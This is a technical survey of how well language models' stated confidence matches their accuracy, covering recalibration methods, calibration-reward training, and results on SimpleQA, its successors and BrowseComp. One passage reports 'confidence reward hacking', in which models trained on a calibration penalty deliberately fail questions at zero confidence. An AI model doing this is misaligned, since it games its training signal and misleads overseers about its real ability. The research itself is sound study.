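Here σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The analyst fits a and b by logistic regression on answers already marked right or wrong. If the slope a is positive, the correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a positive slope in all 22 combinations of model and task that it covers.

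Platt scaling can therefore correct overconfidence without adding any information about which answers are right. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), it lowered the Brier scores of four models not trained for the forecasting task by 0.077 to 0.102, but changed no model's AUROC by more than 0.003. The paper treats this as a bound on what a correction can achieve rather than a usable method, because the fit requires marked answers from the same domain.

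*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), a method for agents, which are models that work in several steps and can use tools such as web search. On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC cut the ECE from 0.656 to 0.031 but raised the AUROC only from 0.614 to 0.644.

HTC estimates confidence from the probability a model assigns to each token as it writes, rather than from the confidence the agent states. It summarizes these probabilities over the whole run in 48 numbers. Nineteen describe how the probabilities change from step to step, fourteen describe the first and last steps, ten measure how unstable the probabilities are within a step, and five cover the number of steps and their length. A logistic regression uses these numbers to estimate the chance that the final answer is right. The best-performing version drops the uninformative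 numbers, and on Humanity's Last Exam it kept about eight on average.

Zhang and colleagues used 500 of the exam's questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether the answers were correct. They split the questions into five parts and tested the regression on each part after fitting it on the other four. HTC was therefore never tested on answers it had been fitted to, but it did learn from several hundred marked answers to the same exam.

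| Source of the confidence on Humanity's Last Exam | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities in the last step | 0.686 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| HTC fitted on Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| HTC fitted on HotpotQA | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.645 |
| HTC fitted on MMLU-Pro | 0.504 | 0.349 | 0.645 |

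The error can nearly vanish because logistic regression sets its average prediction close to the agent's success rate in the data used to fit it. The figures in the table imply an accuracy of about 10%. (When confidence hardly varies, the Brier score minus the squared ECE is roughly accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which comes to 0.09 for the last-step probabilities.) If the features barely predict which answers are correct, most predictions end up near 10%, and so does the accuracy in most bins.

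Assigning 10% confidence to every answer would do about as well on ECE and give the same Brier score of 0.09, with an AUROC of 0.5. Removing the average overconfidence of 0.656 lowers the Brier score by 0.656², or 0.43, which is nearly all of the improvement from 0.531 to 0.090.

Temperature scaling does much worse because it only divides the log-odds by a number and cannot shift them. It can lower a confidence of 80% towards 50% but never below 50%. If every score starts above 50% and accuracy is 10%, the ECE is therefore at least 0.40. The measured value is 0.436.

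The last three rows of the table show the difference between the two properties most clearly. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several documents, and MMLU-Pro is a broad test of academic knowledge that models find much easier than Humanity's Last Exam. HTC ranks the exam's answers equally well whichever of the three sets its regression was fitted on, yet its ECE ranges from 0.031 to 0.504. HTC was also poorly calibrated when fitted on Humanity's Last Exam and applied to MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its ECE there was 0.748 because it predicted failure on problems that the agent mostly solved.

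HTC could have improved the ranking, since it uses information that the stated confidence may not reflect. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.593 to 0.706. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 0.030, which is hard to distinguish from noise. HTC's AUROC there had a standard deviation of 0.020 between runs. The AUROC was also 0.024 higher with temperature scaling than without it, although temperature scaling cannot reorder answers when it applies one temperature to all of them. At 10% accuracy, the 500 questions also give HTC only about 50 right answers to learn from.

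HTC's error of 0.031 is good evidence that someone with a set of graded answers can predict how often an agent will succeed on this exam. This is useful to a company whose customers keep asking the same kind of question. The result is only weak evidence about the agent's own judgement, which HTC neither uses nor changes.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence in training

Training can change the confidence that a model itself states. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, which uses reinforcement learning: the model attempts many questions, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence. RLCR subtracts a Brier penalty:

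$$R = z-(c-z)^2,$$

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a question that the model has a probability p of getting right, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, and it is then p².

The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the best possible score by deliberately giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence. Its calibration error and accuracy would both be zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They observed a selective form of it on practical datasets, where models failed some questions on purpose, and proved that RLCR's reward does not encourage it.

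On very hard questions, though, RLCR gives a model little incentive to try. With a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.01 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward with a wider margin between right and wrong answers, in which any right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. With both of its confidence terms weighted at 1, the same honest attempt earns 0.11 on average.

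Xuan and colleagues did not test this on Humanity's Last Exam. Their hardest test was SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 checked questions from SimpleQA, which three small Qwen models of 3 to 7 billion parameters answered using a search engine over Wikipedia. Across this test and two easier ones, training lowered the ECE by up to 68% and raised the AUROC by up to 17%, both relative to the comparison methods. The higher AUROC means the trained models had become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which uniformly lowering their confidence could not have achieved. HTC's rise in AUROC on Humanity's Last Exam, calculated the same way, was 5%.

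It is uncertain whether this would carry over to a large model on expert-level questions. One obstacle, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that this kind of training learns only from confidence values the model happens to produce. A model that almost always states 90% or more will seldom state 10%, so it will seldom receive the higher reward for stating 10% on a question it got wrong.

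## SimpleQA and its successors: confidence on short factual questions

SimpleQA, from which Humanity's Last Exam took its confidence prompt, asks for single facts, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. This avoids most of the difficulty of interpreting wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam, which can come from an error anywhere in a long argument. A model without web search either remembers the answer or has to guess, so its confidence should depend mainly on how well it remembers.

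### How OpenAI chose the questions

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote its 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that should not change over time. Annotators saw four answers from OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one was incorrect. For most of the work, all four answers came from GPT-4 models with different release dates. Towards the end, GPT-3.5 replaced one of these models to make the questions slightly easier.

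This filter is much less strict than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, where a single correct answer disqualified an exact-match question. A SimpleQA question could pass even if three of the four answers were right. But "I don't know" did not count as incorrect, so the rule favored questions that had led a model to state something false. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) says that most questions "had to induce hallucinations from either GPT‑4o or GPT‑3.5".

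A second annotator answered each SimpleQA question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only questions on which the two agreed. A third annotator then answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions and disagreed with the answer key on 5.6% of them. Wei and colleagues traced half of these disagreements to real faults, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that contradict each other. They estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%, which could raise a calibration error by about three points at most.

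A ChatGPT model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the answer key is incorrect even if it is hedged, while one that gives no answer and contradicts nothing is not attempted. These were some of the original results:

| Model | Correct (%) | Not attempted (%) | Incorrect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 |
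| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 |

The annotators had filtered the questions against OpenAI's models, so Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude to check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude also scored low, and Wei and colleagues concluded that SimpleQA is probably hard for leading models in general. The check is reasonable but a little weaker than the scores suggest, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer a third of the questions. It got 44% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

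### Stated confidence and answer frequency

In one of two calibration tests, Wei and colleagues asked four OpenAI models for a "best guess" and a confidence score from 0% to 100%, then sorted the answers into 15 confidence intervals of equal width. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it. The larger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were better calibrated than GPT-4o mini and o1-mini.

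The SimpleQA paper also asked each question 100 times, with the models set to vary their answers, and measured confidence as the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. If a model named the same person in 40 of 100 attempts, and no other answer came up more often, its confidence in that name was 40%. Accuracy again rose with confidence. The two were roughly equal for o1-preview and further apart for the other models.

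The contrast suggests that much of o1-preview's overconfidence arises when it puts a percentage on its answer. If the model had firmly learned a false fact, it would repeat the same wrong answer in most attempts, so its answer frequency would also be too high. Instead, its answers vary about as much as they should given its accuracy, but its stated percentage does not reflect that variation. Repeated sampling can reveal the variation, but a user who sees only one answer and its percentage has no way to detect it.

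Two details of the method favor answer frequency, though. Wei and colleagues counted answers as the same only if the text matched, so "June 24, 1896" and "24 June 1896" would be different answers. This makes some frequencies too low, which can hide overconfidence. They also graded the most frequent of 100 answers, which is likely to be right more often than a single attempt.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, avoided both problems on a sample of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. They graded one main answer, drew ten more attempts, and had a small language model judge which of these meant the same as the main answer. They compared this with several other sources of confidence:

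| Source of confidence on SimpleQA | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges its own answer, yes or no | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Percentages stated for ten guesses | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Answer frequency over ten attempts | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |

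The confidence in the first row is the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes", not a percentage it states. The second row uses stated percentages, but the model lists ten guesses at once, which differs from OpenAI's prompt.

For both models, answer frequency gave a lower ECE and, more importantly, a higher AUROC than either form of self-assessment. The probability of the answer's text separated right answers from wrong ones even better. Much of the information about uncertainty is therefore present while the model writes its answer, but the model uses it poorly when asked how sure it is.

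Measuring confidence by answer frequency still leaves between 32% and 65% of the error found with self-assessment, depending on the model and the type of self-assessment. Part of the remaining error is noise from having only ten attempts, and part probably comes from wrong answers that the models repeat. So the percentages that models state are a large source of overconfidence on SimpleQA, but probably not the only one.

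### Why self-assessment runs high

Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose that a model tends to accept a claim it knows little about simply because the claim appears in its prompt. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, what a character in a James Bond film kept in her cello case. It answered "a gun" and judged that answer correct with a probability of 1.00. It gave the same probability to "a bomb" and "a stash of drugs" when shown them separately. Its probabilities for the competing answers added up to 5.91, but coherent probabilities would total no more than 1.

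They therefore divide the confidence in the main answer by this total, which lowers the confidence in "a gun" to 0.17. They then average the result with answer frequency. On SimpleQA, the combination lowered the ECE to 0.089 for GPT-4.1 and 0.088 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave more confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to 0% when attributed to the user and as high as 60% when attributed to the model. A model asked to rate the answer it has just written, as on SimpleQA, is therefore more prone to overconfidence.

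Answer frequency can also be miscalibrated, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation of when this happens. The explanation starts with base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Suppose that on some group of questions a base model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Giving that answer slightly less probability would improve the model's predictions, so training tends to close the gap. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

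Step-by-step reasoning breaks that condition because the model can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning. Later reinforcement learning to train the model as an assistant has a different objective and may not preserve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, and only base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated. Because o1-preview is a reasoning model, their theory does not predict its good result on SimpleQA, but does not rule it out either.

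Answer frequency is not always a better guide than stated confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the two for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Frequency correlated more strongly with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence worked better for choosing which answers to keep. All the differences were within the margin of error.

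### The same models on easier questions

OpenAI published its calibration results as curves, without an ECE. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, reported ECE for nine models and added two easier datasets: FaVIQ, based on real users' questions, and TriviaQA, an older trivia collection. Chhikara also ran every question a second time as multiple choice, with the right answer and three wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini.

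| Model and question set | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Upper limit on mean confidence (%, own calculation) | Accuracy with options (%) | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1 | 0.450 | 80 | 73.4 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ | 56.2 | 0.315 | 88 | 81.4 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7 | 0.071 | 97 | 95.6 | 0.083 |
| Llama 3 70B, SimpleQA | 12.7 | 0.760 | 89 | 55.8 | 0.239 |
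| Llama 3 70B, FaVIQ | 45.0 | 0.463 | 91 | 72.9 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3 70B, TriviaQA | 82.9 | 0.070 | 90 | 91.4 | 0.026 |

The upper limit is accuracy plus calibration error, as for Humanity's Last Exam, and the actual mean is close to it if the model is overconfident at nearly every confidence level. (The limits count unattempted questions as wrong. If Chhikara left those out of the ECE, the limits rise by up to three points.)

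For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the limit is about 90% on all three sets, while accuracy ranges from 13% to 83%. The model looks very badly calibrated on SimpleQA and fairly well calibrated on TriviaQA, but it may have stated much the same confidence on both. GPT-4o did adjust its confidence, with a limit 17 points lower on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA, but its accuracy was 55 points lower, so the adjustment covered less than a third of the difference.

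Newer models do well on TriviaQA. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.029 for a DeepSeek model and 0.048 for Anthropic's Sonnet, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are rough because the test had only 99 questions, of which the DeepSeek model missed nine. They still show that a stated percentage can separate right answers from wrong very well on such questions.

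### Why answer options change the task

GPT-4o's ECE on SimpleQA fell from 0.450 to 0.037 when it had four options to choose from. Chhikara took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives, and concludes that explicit options help recalibrate a model's confidence.

The numbers fit a simpler explanation, that the options raised accuracy and left stated confidence about the same. Across the nine models, the options raised accuracy on SimpleQA by 38 to 45 points and lowered ECE by 35 to 52 points. If the models had stated the same confidence as before, their ECE would have fallen by about as much as their accuracy rose. GPT-4o's mean confidence was at most 80% without options and at most 77% with them, and it may hardly have changed while accuracy rose to meet it.

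Choosing among options is also easier than recalling a fact. A model that can recall 35% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would get 51% right with four options. GPT-4o got 73%, so it must also have identified right answers that it could not recall, or ruled out wrong ones. The wrong options may have been easy to rule out, since the model that wrote them could answer only 8% of SimpleQA's questions. Users who ask factual questions usually can't supply a list that is certain to contain the answer.

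On TriviaQA, the options slightly raised GPT-4o's ECE, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that they inflated its confidence on questions that were already easy. Overconfidence alone cannot explain the result, because a model that always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of about 0.045 at 95.6% accuracy. Nearly half of GPT-4o's error must come from answers that were right more often than its stated confidence implied.

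### SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA's questions are less varied than their number suggests, and some of the answers are wrong. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found, for instance, 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions in several steps:

- They kept one question per source document and removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664.
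- They dropped questions whose source websites restrict the use of their content by AI developers, which left 1,855.
- They balanced topics and answer types, which left 1,218.
- They removed questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and corrected some answers, which left 1,073.
- They discarded questions that leading models all answered correctly, which left 1,000.

They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range, so that a response of 8,333 now counts as correct where the key says 8,282.

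Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) in their search for ambiguity and conflicting sources, four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. But the two figures describe different sets of questions. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions in earlier steps, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, and a question with a wrong answer key is especially likely to be one of these.

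Cleaning and filtering the questions had opposite effects on Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted. The score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 with the corrections and new numerical ranges, then fell to 55.6 when Haas and colleagues removed the easiest questions. On average, the 13 models they tested scored almost the same on the new set as on the original. A calibration error measured on the new set would reflect both changes, since fewer right answers would be marked wrong but the questions were selected again because models fail them.

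Haas and colleagues report how often models answered and how often they were right, but they did not measure calibration or report stated confidence. There are SimpleQA Verified results for the small Qwen models that Xuan and colleagues trained to state their confidence, but those models could search Wikipedia, so their scores do not show how well a model judges its own memory.

### Versions in other languages

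The best evidence on newer models comes from benchmarks that copy SimpleQA's format for other languages. In *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), every model's accuracy was below its stated confidence wherever that confidence exceeded 50%, and larger models were better calibrated. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar pattern on questions about software development, where accuracy rises with confidence but stays well below it.

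*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) contains 938 questions about Korean culture, each of which at least one of four commercial models had failed. It reports ECE for most of the open models tested, calculated only on the questions a model attempted. The results help to explain why larger models seem better calibrated. Between the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 6.6% to 28.3% while ECE fell from 92 to 70 points. Both versions are within two points of the always-certain baseline. The larger version had a lower ECE because it answered more questions correctly, and its confidence was hardly lower.

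Calibration error also depends on how confident a model says it is, not only on its size and accuracy. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B got 17.4% of its attempted questions right, almost the same share as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but its ECE was 68 compared with Gemma's 81, mostly because it stated lower confidence.

The most recent of these benchmarks is *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, July 2026), which has 1,064 questions on local culture in 11 languages, written from sources in each language instead of translated from English. Its filter for easy questions was looser than SimpleQA's. Three models tried each question five times, and human reviewers could revise, replace or reclassify the questions that the models often got right.

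The confidence prompt asks the model to act as a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge, but to consider its blind spots and not overstate what it knows. Most models were still overconfident. When they stated more than 90% confidence, they were right only 20% to 50% of the time.

| Model | ECE on MSQA (points) | Accuracy in the main test (%) | Always-certain baseline (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
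| GPT-5.2-high | 34.1 | 44.5 (listed as GPT-5.2) | 55.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.1 | 67.9 | 32.1 |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 56.8 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.9 | 39.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 68.2 | 24.9 | 75.1 |

Chen and colleagues call GPT-5.2-high's calibration reasonable, which is generous for an error of 34 points. A model with 44.5% accuracy that gave 50% confidence on every question would have an error of 5.5 points. Qwen3-Next has twice GPT-5.2-high's error, but it also answered far fewer questions correctly. Qwen3-Next's error is 91% of the baseline, lower than DeepSeek-V3.2's 97%.

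Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is higher than its baseline, which overconfidence alone cannot cause. Either the model was underconfident on many answers, or its accuracy was lower in the calibration test, which used a different prompt from the main test. Lower accuracy is plausible because scores vary widely between the paper's experiments. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 39.0% in the main test but 18.5% in an experiment on web search. The baselines in the table are therefore approximate, and Gemini's is probably too low.

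### Results from 2026 models

The newest calibration results on the original SimpleQA come from models trained specifically for calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) introduced a method that trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons. On a 30-billion-parameter model, a rival method reached a lower ECE, but CALIBER had a much higher AUROC.

Recent figures for leading commercial models come from other question sets. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better than older ones.

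*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how well models from six developers answer questions from evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% to 100%. When the evidence was easy to find, its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5% but only 83% were right, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of about 16 points is much smaller than GPT-4o's error of 45 on SimpleQA, but it is close to the maximum of 17 possible at 83% accuracy, since confidence cannot exceed 100%.

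## BrowseComp: confidence of models that search the web

A model that can search the web does not have to rely on memory, so its confidence should depend on what it finds. OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test such models on facts that are hard to find. Xuan and colleagues cite BrowseComp as evidence that agents with search tools have higher calibration errors than models without them. Later results also show that search can make a model more confident in its wrong answers, but not that it generally raises calibration error.

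### Hard to find, easy to check

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short, stable answers, like those of SimpleQA. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), the question writers started from a fact and combined several of its characteristics into a question. They then checked that four systems failed it: GPT-4o with and without browsing, o1, and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long web searches. They also ran five Google searches to check that the answer was not on the first page of results.

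*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon et al., 2025) used the same method for 289 questions about Chinese topics. One published question asks for a well-known television drama whose second female lead entered show business in 1993, whose lead actress has a husband from the city of Huzhou, and whose lead actor later performed at China's televised Spring Festival Gala. Finding the drama from these clues would mean going through the casts of a great many dramas, while checking the answer, *Love of Parents*, only requires looking up three actors. A wrong drama may fit two of the clues, and an agent that stops there has some evidence for its answer, but not enough.

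Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *LoHoSearch* that Deep Research answered 51.5% of BrowseComp's questions correctly at release and that the strongest models now exceed 90%. A model that is 90% accurate and always claims certainty has a calibration error of only 10 percentage points, so calibration results are more informative for 2025 models and on harder successor benchmarks.

### With and without search

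Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models without browsing and nine search products, and computed the ECE with five bins. They conclude that search increases calibration error, as OpenAI had reported for BrowseComp, and give DeepSeek-R1 as their example. The table shows some of their results, and its last column gives the upper limit on mean confidence (accuracy plus calibration error).

| System on BrowseComp-ZH | Search | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Upper limit on mean confidence (%, own calculation) |
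|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 23.2 | 59 | 82 |
| DeepSeek (Deep Think) | yes | 7.6 | 65 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 8.7 | 72 | 81 |
| DeepSeek (Standard) | yes | 4.8 | 66 | 71 |
| o1 | no | 29.1 | 52 | 81 |
| Doubao (Deep Search) | yes | 26.0 | 61 | 87 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | yes | 42.9 | 9 | 52 |

With search, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose by 6 points, but its accuracy fell by almost 16 points, so its average confidence probably fell too. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages overrode the model's correct knowledge. If so, search made its answers less accurate, but this isn't evidence that search inflates confidence. DeepSeek's standard product, which presumably runs V3, had a lower calibration error than V3 alone.

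Across all 24 systems, the median calibration error was 56 for the search products and 70 for the models without browsing, although their median accuracies differed by only 4 points. Deep Research had both the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error. The products differ from the models in more than search, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of search, but they do not support a general rule that search worsens calibration.

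Xuan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by having a small Qwen model answer the same questions from memory, with a search tool, and again after reinforcement learning had trained it to search. They looked only at questions it got wrong all three times, so that differences in accuracy could not affect the result. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% to 90% with search and 95% after training. On HotpotQA it rose from 86% to 91% and then 97%. With a code interpreter on competition mathematics, confidence fell instead, on one set from 97% to 87%.

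Their explanation is that code gives definite feedback, while search results are noisy and ambiguous. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search engine returns relevant-looking pages whether or not they contain the answer.

A model's confidence in its wrong answers can rise while its overall calibration improves. On Natural Questions, search and training together raised one model's accuracy from 15.5% to 43.1%. Before, when it answered from memory, the model was overconfident by about 72 points, assuming it was as confident in its other answers as in the wrong ones that Xuan and colleagues measured. Afterward, it would have been overconfident by 57 points even if it had stated 100% confidence every time.

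*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) concludes that search made four commercial models systematically overconfident, but its results are weak evidence for this. The paper reports that search raised both accuracy and ECE for all four models on 783 factual questions. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, and its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17. However, the average confidence of a model that is right 90.7% of the time can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.093, so overconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE of 0.17. The other three models' ECEs with search also exceed the limits set by their accuracy. In addition, the paper counts 131 wrong answers from GPT-5 on questions where it searched, but an accuracy of 90.7% allows only 73 wrong answers on the whole set.

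The effect may also vary by subject. In forecasting, *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped with macroeconomics and sports but was often neutral or harmful in politics and in science and technology.

### The same models with a better search engine

Live web search makes it hard to tell whether an agent found poor evidence or judged good evidence badly. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, therefore replaced the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They kept 830 BrowseComp questions for which human annotators had confirmed that the collection contains the necessary evidence. Each model searched the collection with BM25, which matches words, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings and finds far more of the relevant documents. The confidence prompt follows BrowseComp's, and calibration error is measured as RMS error, as in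 Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 (%) | Accuracy with Qwen3 search (%) | RMS error with BM25 | RMS error with Qwen3 search | Rise in upper limit on mean confidence (points, own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 13.5 | 9.1 | 10 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 12.6 | 16.8 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 28.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 40.3 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 2 |
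| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 21.6 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 22.0 | 12.8 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 69.0 | 54.7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 57.4 | 59.8 | 9 |

Better search raised the accuracy of all nine models and lowered the calibration error of seven. For those seven, calibration error fell by less than accuracy rose, which suggests that they also became roughly 2 to 17 points more confident. Their larger gains in accuracy justified the added confidence.

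Qwen3-32B, which searched less than once per question on average, seems to have gained slightly more confidence than accuracy. o3's higher error is harder to interpret, but the model may have been underconfident in many right answers, as it was on school mathematics.

These calibration errors may be several points too low. If the code used to compute them left out the last bin, as Scale's seems to have done, it excluded the 130 most confident of the 830 answers, a much larger share than on Humanity's Last Exam.

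Searching more had a different effect from searching with a better tool. With BM25, gpt-oss-120B made about 2 searches per question at low reasoning effort and 19 at high effort. Its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 28.7%, but its calibration error also rose, from 43.6 to 46.5, so its confidence must have risen by about as much as its accuracy. Calibration error clearly fell with more effort only for the smaller gpt-oss-20B, from 40.9 to 33.4 with BM25, although Chen and colleagues describe the fall as a general tendency.

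Newer agents are still overconfident on harder questions. Zhao and colleagues built LoHoSearch, a set of 544 questions, from a network of links between Wikipedia pages, and used BrowseComp's prompt to ask models for their confidence. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of 11 models at 34.7%, with an ECE of 48 points. Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all had close to 16% accuracy, but their ECEs were 31, 35 and 56 points, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 13.3% accuracy and an ECE of 72 points.

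At such low accuracy, the high calibration errors mean that the models expressed too little uncertainty, although Zhao and colleagues interpret them as a sign of "considerable uncertainty". Some of the error may arise because several models left out confidence statements, which BrowseComp's grading prompt, like that of Humanity's Last Exam, records as 100%.

### Choosing among repeated answers

Even when a model's confidence is far too high, its more confident answers can still be more likely to be correct. Ou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseConf*, grouped two models' BrowseComp answers by stated confidence. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 30% of the time overall. Its accuracy was near zero below 70% confidence and 53% at 90% to 94% confidence. Above 95% confidence, accuracy was more than twice the overall average.

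o3's confidence on Humanity's Last Exam showed no such pattern. One likely reason is that BrowseComp answers are easy to check. An agent that has found a page matching every clue is in a very different position from one that has run out of leads and guesses. The prompt in BrowseConf also forbade the models to say that they could not find an answer, so the low-confidence group probably contains many guesses of this kind.

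Ou and colleagues then let each model try a question up to ten times. They compared a simple majority vote, a vote weighted by confidence, and a rule that stops at the first answer above a confidence threshold. If no answer reaches the threshold, the rule picks the one with the highest confidence. They chose the threshold using separate questions.

| Accuracy on BrowseComp (%) | One attempt | Majority vote of 10 | Confidence-weighted vote of 10 | Stop when confident | At least one of 10 right |
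|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.8 | 47.5 | 52.2 | 52.1 (3.8 attempts on average) | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 41.3 (5.7 attempts on average) | 68.6 |

Using confidence gave better results than the plain vote for both models, and the stopping rule did so with about half the attempts or fewer. But the last column shows that the models often found the right answer and then failed to select it.

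Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer each LoHoSearch question 16 times and combined the attempts using BrowseComp's scheme. A single attempt was right 9.3% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right on 38.3% of the questions. Choosing the most confident answer to each question gave 24.6% accuracy, higher than either voting method. If confidence had been unrelated to correctness, accuracy would have been about 9.3%, the same as picking an attempt at random.

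DeepSeek-V4-Flash's confidence was therefore useful for choosing answers despite an ECE of 48 points. Voting does worse because an agent may find the right answer to a very hard question only once or twice in 16 attempts, so a wrong answer that it repeats more often wins.

### When search justifies more confidence

When a model's search finds evidence that settles a question, its confidence should rise, but by no more than its chance of being right. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. With BM25, it retrieved only 16% of those documents on average and answered 14.6% correctly. A well-calibrated agent would therefore be about 93% confident when it has all the evidence and much less confident otherwise. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) similarly requires the evidence to be both clear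 and sufficient before an agent answers.

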